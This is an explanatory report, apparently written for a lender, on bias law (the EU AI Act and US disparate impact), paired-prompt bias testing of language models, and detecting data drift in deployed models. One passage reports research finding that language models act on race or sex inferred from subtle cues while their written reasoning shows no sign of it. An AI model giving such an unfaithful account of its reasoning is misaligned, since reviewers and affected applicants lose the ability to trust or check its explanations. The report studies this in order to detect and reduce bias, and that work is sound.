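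Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would cover a European lender that built its own scoring model, because the AI Act generally classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The same permission extends to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, which could include the lender's assistant. For them, the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

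In every case, six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
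- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have sufficed.

The ban on access by other parties may make it hard for a lender to send the data to an outside auditor. The deletion rule may limit long-term monitoring unless the lender keeps only group totals. Guessing ethnicity from surnames may not avoid the rules, because the guess could also count as sensitive data.

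Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias. For everyone else, Article 4a permits bias checks but does not require them.

### Disparate impact in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more without adequate justification. The lender's postcode rule would normally raise a question of disparate impact, since nobody adopted it to exclude group B.

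In lending, federal regulators have largely abandoned this second theory. The CFPB's final rule of April 2026 provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. The rule still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

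The legal dispute is about how to read the Act. The CFPB argues that employment and housing laws refer to the effects of a practice, while the Act prohibits only discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. Opponents point to congressional reports from the 1970s that supported considering effects. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn parts of the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a civil rights group's suit as the second against the rule.

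Lenders can't ignore disparate impact in the meantime. It still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB's rule does not change state laws, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, New Jersey and Massachusetts, which brought the Earnest case, as states with strict rules.

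Disparate-impact theory has a firmer legal basis in hiring, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

Federal enforcement has nevertheless retreated. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC told its offices to close investigations of disparate-impact charges by 30 September 2025. After the EEOC closed a former Amazon driver's charge, the driver sued the agency. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) said the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines that contain the four-fifths test, was unconstitutional. By October, a proposal to rescind the guidelines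 had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

None of this repeals Title VII. The employment law firm Constangy notes in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) that only Congress or the Supreme Court can end disparate-impact liability under the statute. Another law firm, Ogletree, notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Constangy advises employers to keep auditing outcomes, particularly from AI tools, and warns that buying a tool from a vendor does not transfer the risk.

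Searching for a less unequal model has become more legally sensitive. The CFPB worries that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider race when they design policies, and its remaining ban on intentional proxies covers criteria meant to help a group as well as those meant to harm one. A lender that wants to choose a model because it approves more people of one race should take legal advice first. Adding information that improves predictions for everyone, such as the bank-statement check, is probably easier to defend.

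### Paired prompts for language models

Staff can test a language model with paired prompts, even though it has no fixed list of inputs to shuffle. They write a prompt and submit it twice, changing only one signal of group membership, such as a name or dialect.

Suppose the lender's assistant decides whether to offer a payment holiday to customers in difficulty. Staff write 500 requests and submit each one twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The assistant gives the same decision in 445 pairs. In 40 pairs only the group A name gets the offer, and in 15 only the group B name does. The difference in offer rates is (40 − 15) ÷ 500, or 5 percentage points. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the 55 pairs with differing decisions would occur only about once in a thousand tests.

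Pairing reduces the number of cases needed, because both versions describe the same finances. Comparing unrelated customers could require about 1,560 in each group to detect a gap of this size. Staff should use many names, since a single name may also suggest age, religion or social class. When the test varies dialect, fluent speakers should check that both versions mean the same thing and are equally polite. Submitting each request twice shows how often the assistant's answer changes at random.

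Test results can depend heavily on how realistic the prompt is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on hiring decisions. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction to avoid bias was enough. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, even when the models were told to avoid bias. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

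Where biases appeared, they consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The research on dialect, by contrast, found that models judged African American English unfavourably, so a test that uses only names could be misleading about how a model treats the same group. The lender should test for differences in both directions, with the assistant's full instructions in place.

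Reading a model's explanations can't replace these tests. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race or sex from subtle clues, such as a candidate's college, and become biased without any sign of it in their written reasoning. A model might reject one candidate for a short work history and accept another with the same history. Each explanation would sound reasonable alone, so a reviewer would have to compare the two to notice the inconsistency.

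Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by neutralising the internal directions associated with race and sex while the model ran. The gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, with little loss of performance. The lender could not do this with its hosted assistant. It could remove names before the text reaches the model, but colleges, addresses and dialect would still carry some of the same information.

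## How drift develops and why it goes unnoticed

Tests for false answers and unequal treatment show how a system performs only at the time of the test. The lender's scoring model can become less accurate as the applicants and the economy change, even if nobody alters it.

### Which part of the data changes

Let X stand for the inputs on an application and Y for its label, repaid or defaulted. The joint distribution P(X,Y) is how often each combination of inputs and label occurs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) factors it in two equivalent ways:

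P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of application arrives, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for that kind of application. P(Y) is the overall share of borrowers who repay or default, and P(X|Y) is how often each kind of application occurs among repayers and among defaulters. The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the joint distribution, so it can't change unless some of these parts do. There are three main types of change:

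- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The advertising campaign that attracts younger applicants is an example, provided that they repay as often as earlier applicants with the same details.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Defaults double, but defaulters have the same mix of incomes and debts as before.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes, and so does P(X|Y). A rise in living costs is an example if it makes borrowers on low incomes default more often but not those on high incomes.

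Label shift also alters each applicant's risk. Suppose the overall default rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The odds of default rise by a factor of (10/90) ÷ (5/95), or about 2.1, for every applicant. An applicant whose risk the model estimates at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, now has odds of about 2.1 to 9, a risk of 19 per cent. The model's estimates are therefore too low, but it still ranks applicants as well as before, so its AUROC does not change.

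According to Tasche's *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate shift is also called "population drift", and label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some researchers use "concept shift" only for abrupt changes. Tasche also reports the criticism that covariate shift and label shift alone are often too simple for real problems. A recession, for example, may change both who applies for loans and how reliably they repay.

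### Faults in the data pipeline

A data pipeline is the software that collects and converts inputs before they reach the model. If an update to the lender's application form sends monthly income where the model expects annual income, every applicant will seem to earn a twelfth of their real income. On a chart this looks like a severe covariate shift, but the applicants have not changed, and the fix is to repair the software.

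Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that even routine updates to hospital records software can change what a model's inputs mean. Their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the data-management software changed. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently, and the model worked again after researchers adjusted its inputs. The supplement also cites a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, which found that one in six diagnostic categories immediately became more than 20 per cent more or less common when American hospitals adopted new diagnostic codes.

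Faults can affect labels too. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examined models that predict poor kidney function from patients' records. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories adopted a new formula and recorded the result under a different code. A model could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be marked wrong because the result appeared under the other code. When the researchers combined all six codes into one outcome, the 2017 model did as well on 2018 patients as a newly trained one, with an AUROC of about 0.91 for both.

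Not every technical change causes a detectable shift in the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did find shifts at another hospital, caused by changes in how often doctors ordered two other tests.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift also varies in speed, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes several patterns. In sudden drift, a new relationship replaces the old one at a particular moment. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the share of patients with congestive heart failure who received certain hospital consultations fell from 7.5 to 1.8 per cent after Medicare, the American public health insurer, stopped paying for them. For lenders, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in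 the economy or loan policy as a common cause of concept drift.

A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes can reverse a model's ranking. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* trained models to predict which callers would hang up, using data from before the centre reorganised its staff. On later calls, the models that used only basic inputs had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

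In gradual drift, old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes more common. As more people in England took statins, for instance, older models' predictions of heart disease became less accurate. Some researchers distinguish gradual drift from incremental drift, in which the relationship passes through many intermediate stages. Slow change is harder to notice. If the lender has 1,000 labelled cases a month and its model is 90 per cent accurate, each monthly figure has a margin of error of almost 2 percentage points. A decline of half a point a month would be too small to detect from one month to the next, but it would lower accuracy by 6 points in a year.

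In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, often with the seasons. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model's accuracy varied with the season, even though the developers had made the month of surgery available as an input.

### The same fall in accuracy from two causes

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a month. The model is right in 95 per cent of easy cases (salaried applicants with long credit histories) and 70 per cent of hard cases (self-employed applicants with short histories). The table compares the starting position with two possible changes.

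| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 800, of which 95% right | 200, of which 70% right | 40 + 60 = 100 | 90% |
| More hard cases apply | 400, of which 95% right | 600, of which 70% right | 20 + 180 = 200 | 80% |
| Easy cases become less predictable | 800, of which 82.5% right | 200, of which 70% right | 140 + 60 = 200 | 80% |

When the share of hard cases among applicants triples, the model is still as accurate as before on each kind of applicant. This is a covariate shift, and staff can see the change in the mix as soon as the applications arrive. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls such a change a "sub-population shift".

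If large employers start cutting jobs, some salaried borrowers who would once have repaid might default, making the easy cases less predictable. This is concept drift. The applications show the same incomes, debts and job histories as before, so staff can't detect the drift by checking the inputs and have to wait for the labels.

Even with labels, a fall in accuracy does not prove that the model is out of date. As *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out, the usual measures can't distinguish a model that has failed to adapt from data that have become harder to predict. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, the F1 score of a fixed model fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. But a model trained on the third period also scored lower on the fourth period (0.22) than on the first (0.30). Fraud had become rarer by then, which tends to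 lower F1 by itself.

Ji and colleagues deal with this by training a new model on recent data and testing both models on recent cases. If more of the lender's applicants were now hard to judge, the new model might also score only 80 per cent. If the easy cases had changed instead, the new model would be more likely to outperform the old one.

Comparing the old model with a newly trained one can change the conclusion drawn from the old model's score alone, in either direction. In the study, a model's score fell significantly from one year to the next for 72 predictions, but the new model was not significantly better for 35 of them. For another 61 predictions, the new model was significantly better although the old one's score had not fallen significantly. The old model that predicted who would have a colonoscopy scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data scored much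 higher still.

### Why the fall stays hidden

The lender learns about errors late. If it counts a loan as good when the borrower has kept up payments for a year, it will not have complete labels for January's loans until the following January. In the example above, a fall from 90 to 80 per cent accuracy means 100 extra errors a month, or 1,200 before the first full set of labels is ready.

Partial labels can mislead in the meantime. A default is known when it happens, but a loan counts as good only at the end of the year, so the labels that arrive early are mostly defaults. If staff use only those labels, the model will look worse than it is, and if they treat every other loan as good, it will look better than it is.

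Because refused applicants never get a label, the lender will have no record of applicants becoming safer, as in the earlier example of postcode Y. But if applicants become riskier, some of those it approves will default, and the losses will eventually appear in its accounts.

A model's own decisions can also alter the labels. If staff phone every borrower with a high risk score and offer lower monthly payments, some will repay because of the call, and the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. A live medical alert poses a similar problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* notes that alerts may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and blood cultures, and that these orders may have affected the model's later scores.

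The model's confidence can't replace labels for measuring accuracy. A fixed scoring model always gives the same score to the same inputs. If the easy cases become less predictable but the applications look the same, the distribution of scores doesn't change, so a chart of average confidence would stay flat even if accuracy fell by 10 points.

Drift may also affect only part of the population, and an overall average can hide it. Ji and colleagues tested 1,010 tasks, each of which was to predict a medical outcome in a particular year, such as having a colonoscopy in 2020. The previous year's model was significantly worse than a new one for patients as a whole in 9.7 per cent of tasks, but significantly worse for some subgroup in 93 per cent. The second figure is high partly because their algorithm searched for the patients on whom the older model did worst. It could use those patients' outcomes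 to define the subgroup, so a hospital might not have been able to identify them in advance.

### A sepsis alert switched off during the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a widely used model, made by the software company Epic Systems, that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, blame the COVID-19 pandemic. It changed which patients were in hospital (covariate shift) and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis (concept drift), which led to spurious alerts.

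Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

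Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains some of the rise in the share of patients with an alert, but removing healthier patients can't increase the number of alerts. The share would have been 14 per cent if the 953 alerts had been spread over 6,634 patients.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures do not show how many of the extra alerts were false. Some new patients may have been ill enough to justify an alert. The hospital acted because nurses reported too many alerts. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss cases of sepsis, nurses would have had no extra alerts to report.

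### Steady accuracy with less useful predictions

A less obvious case is the model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the model's original formula to the records of 7.2 million veterans. It recalculated scores for every year from 2016 to 2020, including the years before the model came into use in 2019, and counted the tenth of patients with the highest scores as high-risk.

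| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Patients who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Share of those patients whom the model had flagged | about 48% | about 48% |
| Share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Accuracy stayed the same because false alarms rose by as much as missed cases fell. The AUROC was also stable. But a smaller share of the flagged patients needed attention, and the researchers estimate that there were 18,288 more false alarms than there would have been at the 2016 rate.

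Most of this change came from the outcome becoming rarer. The model flags 10 per cent of patients and catches about 48 per cent of cases, so when 3 per cent of patients are cases, about 14 per cent of its flags are right (0.48 × 3 ÷ 10). The model ranked patients about as well as before, much as it would under label shift. People also avoided hospitals during the pandemic, so the rarer outcome does not necessarily mean that veterans were healthier. None of the researchers' measures declined significantly from 2016 to 2018.

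A model can keep ranking patients well while its probabilities become less accurate, which matters when staff use the probabilities themselves. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The inputs drifted considerably, especially the patients' main complaint. The average AUROC, which measures ranking, rose slightly from 0.860 to 0.875. But the model's probabilities were also added up to predict how many beds the hospital would need, and the error in that prediction rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds a day. The starting error is optimistically low because it comes from the period used for training, so part of the increase may not be drift.

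*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), a study of four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, also found that calibration often worsened before any detectable change in how well the systems ranked patients. Missing and late inputs were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. A study of four systems at one organisation can't establish that these data problems caused the decline, but staff can observe missing and late inputs without waiting for labels.

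### How common decline is

The most quoted figure on the subject, that 91 per cent of models get worse with time, comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The paper paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and found degradation in 91 per cent of the 128 pairs. Each pair went through 20,000 simulated releases. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a random later time. The measure was the model's average squared error at that later time divided by its error just after training, so a value of 2 means that the error had doubled.

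They did not state how large an increase counted as degradation, so the figure does not show how much worse the models became. The datasets were also less varied than their number suggests. Fifteen concerned flight delays at different airports, 11 share prices, four hospital waiting times and two the weather. All the models predicted quantities rather than categories such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and none was in real use. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that the 91 per cent is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

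Vela and colleagues' results suggest that some models are much more sensitive than others to changes that are hard to see. On the same weather data, a neural network became unreliable after about a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. They go further and argue that "AI aging" is separate from drift, because they chose datasets without abrupt changes and still saw models fail. But they ruled out only abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, so its relationship to the inputs could still have changed. If the joint distribution of the two had stayed the same, a fixed model's expected error would have too.

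### Models that stay accurate for years

Other models have also performed well years after their training data were collected. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients admitted to Hong Kong hospitals in 2018. A model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data performed best, so more recent training data were not always better.

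*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a model that predicts blood culture results. The model ran for a year in Amsterdam without its output being shown to doctors. Hospital practice changed a good deal as COVID-19 restrictions eased, but all three monthly measures of the model's performance stayed within the expected range. That range was wide because an average month had only about 250 patients, about 34 of whom had a positive culture. The monthly AUROC varied between 0.68 and 0.86, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

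*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied a score developed in 2015 to surveys up to 2023. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but its average predicted risk was sometimes wrong. For every 100 adolescents predicted to report a suicide attempt, the number who reported one was about 83 in 2017, 102 in 2021 and 90 in 2023. The predictions were furthest off two years after the score was developed and almost right after six, so the score's age would have been a poor guide to when it needed correcting.

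## Detecting drift in a predictive model

The lender has to check for drift because it can't infer it from the model's age. The fastest checks are the least conclusive. A change in the applications shows up within days but may do no harm, while a measured fall in accuracy is direct evidence but may take a year to appear. It therefore makes sense to combine several checks, starting with the easiest to run.

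| Step | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose reference data | A trusted past period | What normal data look like |
| 2. Check the pipeline | Today's records | Missing, late or wrongly converted inputs |
| 3. Compare inputs and scores with the reference data | New applications | Changes in who applies, harmful or not |
| 4. Estimate accuracy from the scores | Calibrated probabilities | The effect of a new mix of applicants, if each kind behaves as before |
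| 5. Obtain labels for a small random sample | Time or money | A real loss of accuracy, whatever the cause |
| 6. Set alarm thresholds | The costs of delay and of false alarms | When a change is worth investigating |

### Reference data and the pipeline

The reference data should come from a period when the lender knows the model worked, which requires complete labels for that period. The training data are a poor choice because a model usually fits them better than new data. A full year of applications from after the training period would cover the seasons and let the lender compare each December with the previous one.

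Before any statistical test, software can count missing and late inputs and reject impossible values. Staff can also enter the same few invented applications every day and compare the scores with stored ones. If a score changes, the cause must be in the software or the model.

These checks miss some changes in measurement. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for marketing, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. The tests below would detect the shift but couldn't distinguish it from a real change in who applies.

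### Comparing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of applicants at or below each value of an input. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two periods. If 50 per cent of reference applicants and 70 per cent of this month's earn up to $40,000, and the gap is no wider at any other income, the statistic is 0.20. With n applicants in the reference data and m this month, a gap larger than

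1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. This limit is about 6 percentage points for 1,000 applicants in each period, but only 0.2 points for a million in each. A very large lender would therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter.

Credit analysts more often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide an input, or the model's score, into bins and add up a term for each bin:

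PSI = sum of (new share − reference share) × ln(new share ÷ reference share)

Suppose the lender divides its reference applicants into four equal bins by income, and this month's applicants are poorer.

| Income | Reference | This month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
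| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. The index in this example is about 0.23, just below the threshold for a major change, even though the share of applicants in the top bin has more than halved.

The lender should keep the reference data fixed. If this change happened in six equal monthly steps and staff compared each month with the one before, the index would never reach 0.01.

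### Why the customary cutoffs are unreliable

Suitable cutoffs for the index depend on the sample size and the number of bins. When nothing has changed and the reference data are plentiful, the average index is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new applicants. With ten bins and 100 applicants, this average is 0.09, and the index exceeds 0.1 by chance about 35 per cent of the time. With 10,000 applicants, it exceeds 0.0017 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so a cutoff of 0.1 would not flag values almost 60 times as large.

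du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but that significance tests have their own weakness with very large samples. They suggest a measure that is easier to interpret, the overlap between the two distributions. Adding the smaller share in each bin gives 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80 per cent here, so a fifth of this month's applicants would have to change bins to restore the old pattern.

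Neither measure shows whether the change affects the model. If the shares in the table were reversed, with 40 per cent of applicants in the top income bin, the index would still be 0.23, but the applicants would probably be lower-risk. Monitoring the average score can't replace testing the inputs, because drift in one input can offset drift in another and leave the average unchanged.

### Comparing all the inputs together

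Testing each input separately misses changes in how inputs combine. Suppose that half of applicants rent and half have lived at their address for more than five years, both in the reference data and this month. In the reference data the two facts were unrelated, so each of the four combinations made up 25 per cent. This month, 40 per cent are long-standing renters, 40 per cent are owners who moved recently, and the other two combinations make up 10 per cent each.

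Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change. It gives every pair of applications a similarity between 0 and 1, and then calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the reference data + average similarity within this month's data − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the averages are 0.60 within each period and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.10. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed. Software estimates how large a value chance could produce by shuffling the applications between the two periods many times and recalculating the result each time. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that the measure works well with many inputs, but that its computing time grows with the square of the number of cases. They therefore compare small batches and average the results.

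Another option is to train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones, then test it on applications it has not seen. If nothing has changed, its AUROC will be about 0.5. In the example above it could reach 0.65, because 80 per cent of the new applications have one of the two combinations that became common, compared with 50 per cent of the old ones. Staff can also see which inputs the classifier relies on. They must leave out dates and application numbers, because *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) points out that these separate any two periods even when nothing else has changed.

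These tests, like any that check only the inputs, can't detect pure concept drift. In Oda's simulations, a classifier of this kind detected a change in the inputs within 1,000 cases but never detected pure concept drift.

### Fifty tests a day

If the lender tests 50 inputs every day at the 5 per cent level, it should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day when nothing has changed, or about 75 a month. If the tests were independent, about 8 per cent of days would pass without a false alarm.

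Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 50, the same correction used when comparing many subgroups, reduces false alarms to about one every 20 days but makes each test less sensitive. A lender with 1,000 applications a month would do better to test monthly and focus on the inputs that most affect its decisions.

### How well input alarms predict a loss of accuracy

An alarm that a model's inputs have changed is weak evidence that the model has become less accurate. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the shift caused by the pandemic, after a delay, but the model's AUROC hardly changed.

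The test's sensitivity was also hard to predict. In simulated changes, it detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30 per cent. It detected a 40 per cent increase in male patients when each sample had 4,000 images, but none of the increases tested when each had 500. Kore and colleagues nevertheless recommend monitoring inputs, because an alarm can prompt a hospital to re-test its model when labels are slow or expensive to obtain. This use is reasonable as long as nobody treats an alarm as proof of harm.

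Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that an alarm can correctly detect a harmless change. They altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray models without changing any output. A monitor of those numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

They also changed the images in 30 ways, including blurring, rotating and darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases and the output monitor in 52 per cent. The change in the models' average output best predicted how much their probabilities worsened, but a measure based on the internal numbers best predicted the loss of AUROC. The lender should therefore monitor its model's scores as well as the inputs, and decide which kind of deterioration it most needs to catch.

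Alarms based on a model's inputs can also miss serious failures. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), an input test flagged 43 per cent of batches from a harmless new condition, but only 13 per cent of batches on which a model's errors had grown severely. The test was meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, but it did so only under the condition used to calibrate it.

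Changes in inputs can sometimes seriously harm a model's performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, the fraud study described earlier, attributes its models' decline to changed inputs because it found no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud. Fraud also became rarer, which may explain part of the decline.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model is calibrated, its own probabilities give an estimate of its accuracy. For three decisions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the expected accuracy is

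(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 ≈ 77 per cent

Confidence here means the probability that the decision is right. The lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 10 per cent, so approving an applicant with a 5 per cent risk has a confidence of 0.95, while refusing one with a 20 per cent risk has a confidence of 0.2.

This estimate responds to a change in the mix of applicants. If more applications are hard to judge, average confidence and expected accuracy both fall. The estimate does not respond to concept drift, because a fixed model gives the same scores to the same applications. Suppose the lender makes 100 decisions at each of the three confidences above, and so expects 230 of the 300 to be right. Employers then start cutting jobs, and only 70 of the 100 decisions at 0.9 turn out right. Actual accuracy falls to 70 per cent, but the estimate stays at 77 per cent.

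Average confidence can also be too high when only the inputs change, because models are often overconfident about unfamiliar cases. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this tendency mathematically.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate accuracy that depends less on exact probabilities. If the model is wrong on 10 per cent of the reference data, staff find the confidence value below which 10 per cent of those cases fall. If 16 per cent of this month's cases fall below the same value, the estimated accuracy is 84 per cent. On a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method still assumes that low confidence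 goes with errors in the same way as it did in the reference data.

### What unlabelled data can't reveal

Every method that estimates a model's accuracy on new data without labels needs an assumption about how the data has changed. Garg and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the old labeled data and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's new accuracy. The assumptions must also leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their outcomes. No single method therefore works for every kind of drift.

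Suppose half of the lender's past applicants repaid, and 90 per cent of those who repaid had savings, compared with 30 per cent of those who defaulted. A simple model approves everyone with savings and is right 80 per cent of the time. This month, the share of applicants with savings falls from 60 to 48 per cent.

| Assumption about the change | What stays the same | Accuracy this month |
|---|---|---|
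| Covariate shift | 75% of people with savings repay, and 12.5% of those without | 81.5% |
| Label shift | 90% of repayers have savings, and 30% of defaulters | 76% |

The applications are identical in both rows, but accuracy has risen in one and fallen in the other. The lender cannot tell which has happened from unlabelled applications alone. It needs either labels or outside knowledge, such as news of layoffs.

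### Disagreement between models

Other methods look for new cases where the old data don't determine the right prediction. They create alternative versions of the model that fit the old data about equally well, then measure how much the versions' predictions can differ on the new cases. If the predictions can't differ much, the change in inputs is probably harmless. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor of this type, D3M, and proves that under certain assumptions it flags harmful changes and resists false alarms about harmless ones. This approach can't reveal an error that all the versions share, or pure concept drift, in which the inputs stay familiar.

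The approach also depends on the type of model. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, tested it on groups of neural networks and on groups of decision trees that keep learning as data arrive. They copied each group, trained the copies on new cases with deliberately reversed labels, and measured how much the members then disagreed.

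The method worked well with neural networks but poorly with trees on nearly all of the artificial data streams. In one stream with sudden changes, it took an average of 490 cases to detect a change with neural networks and raised no false alarms, compared with 2,000 cases and 18 false alarms with trees. According to the researchers, these trees learn mainly by growing new branches and can barely adjust existing ones, so their disagreement reveals little about the new data. Lenders often use tree models, but usually fixed ones, which this study did not test. A lender should try such a detector on its own type of model before relying on it.

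### Buying a small sample of labels

A few true outcomes can reveal drift that unlabelled data can't, and in some fields an organisation can pay to obtain them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that a tool has classed as normal, because otherwise no human would check them.

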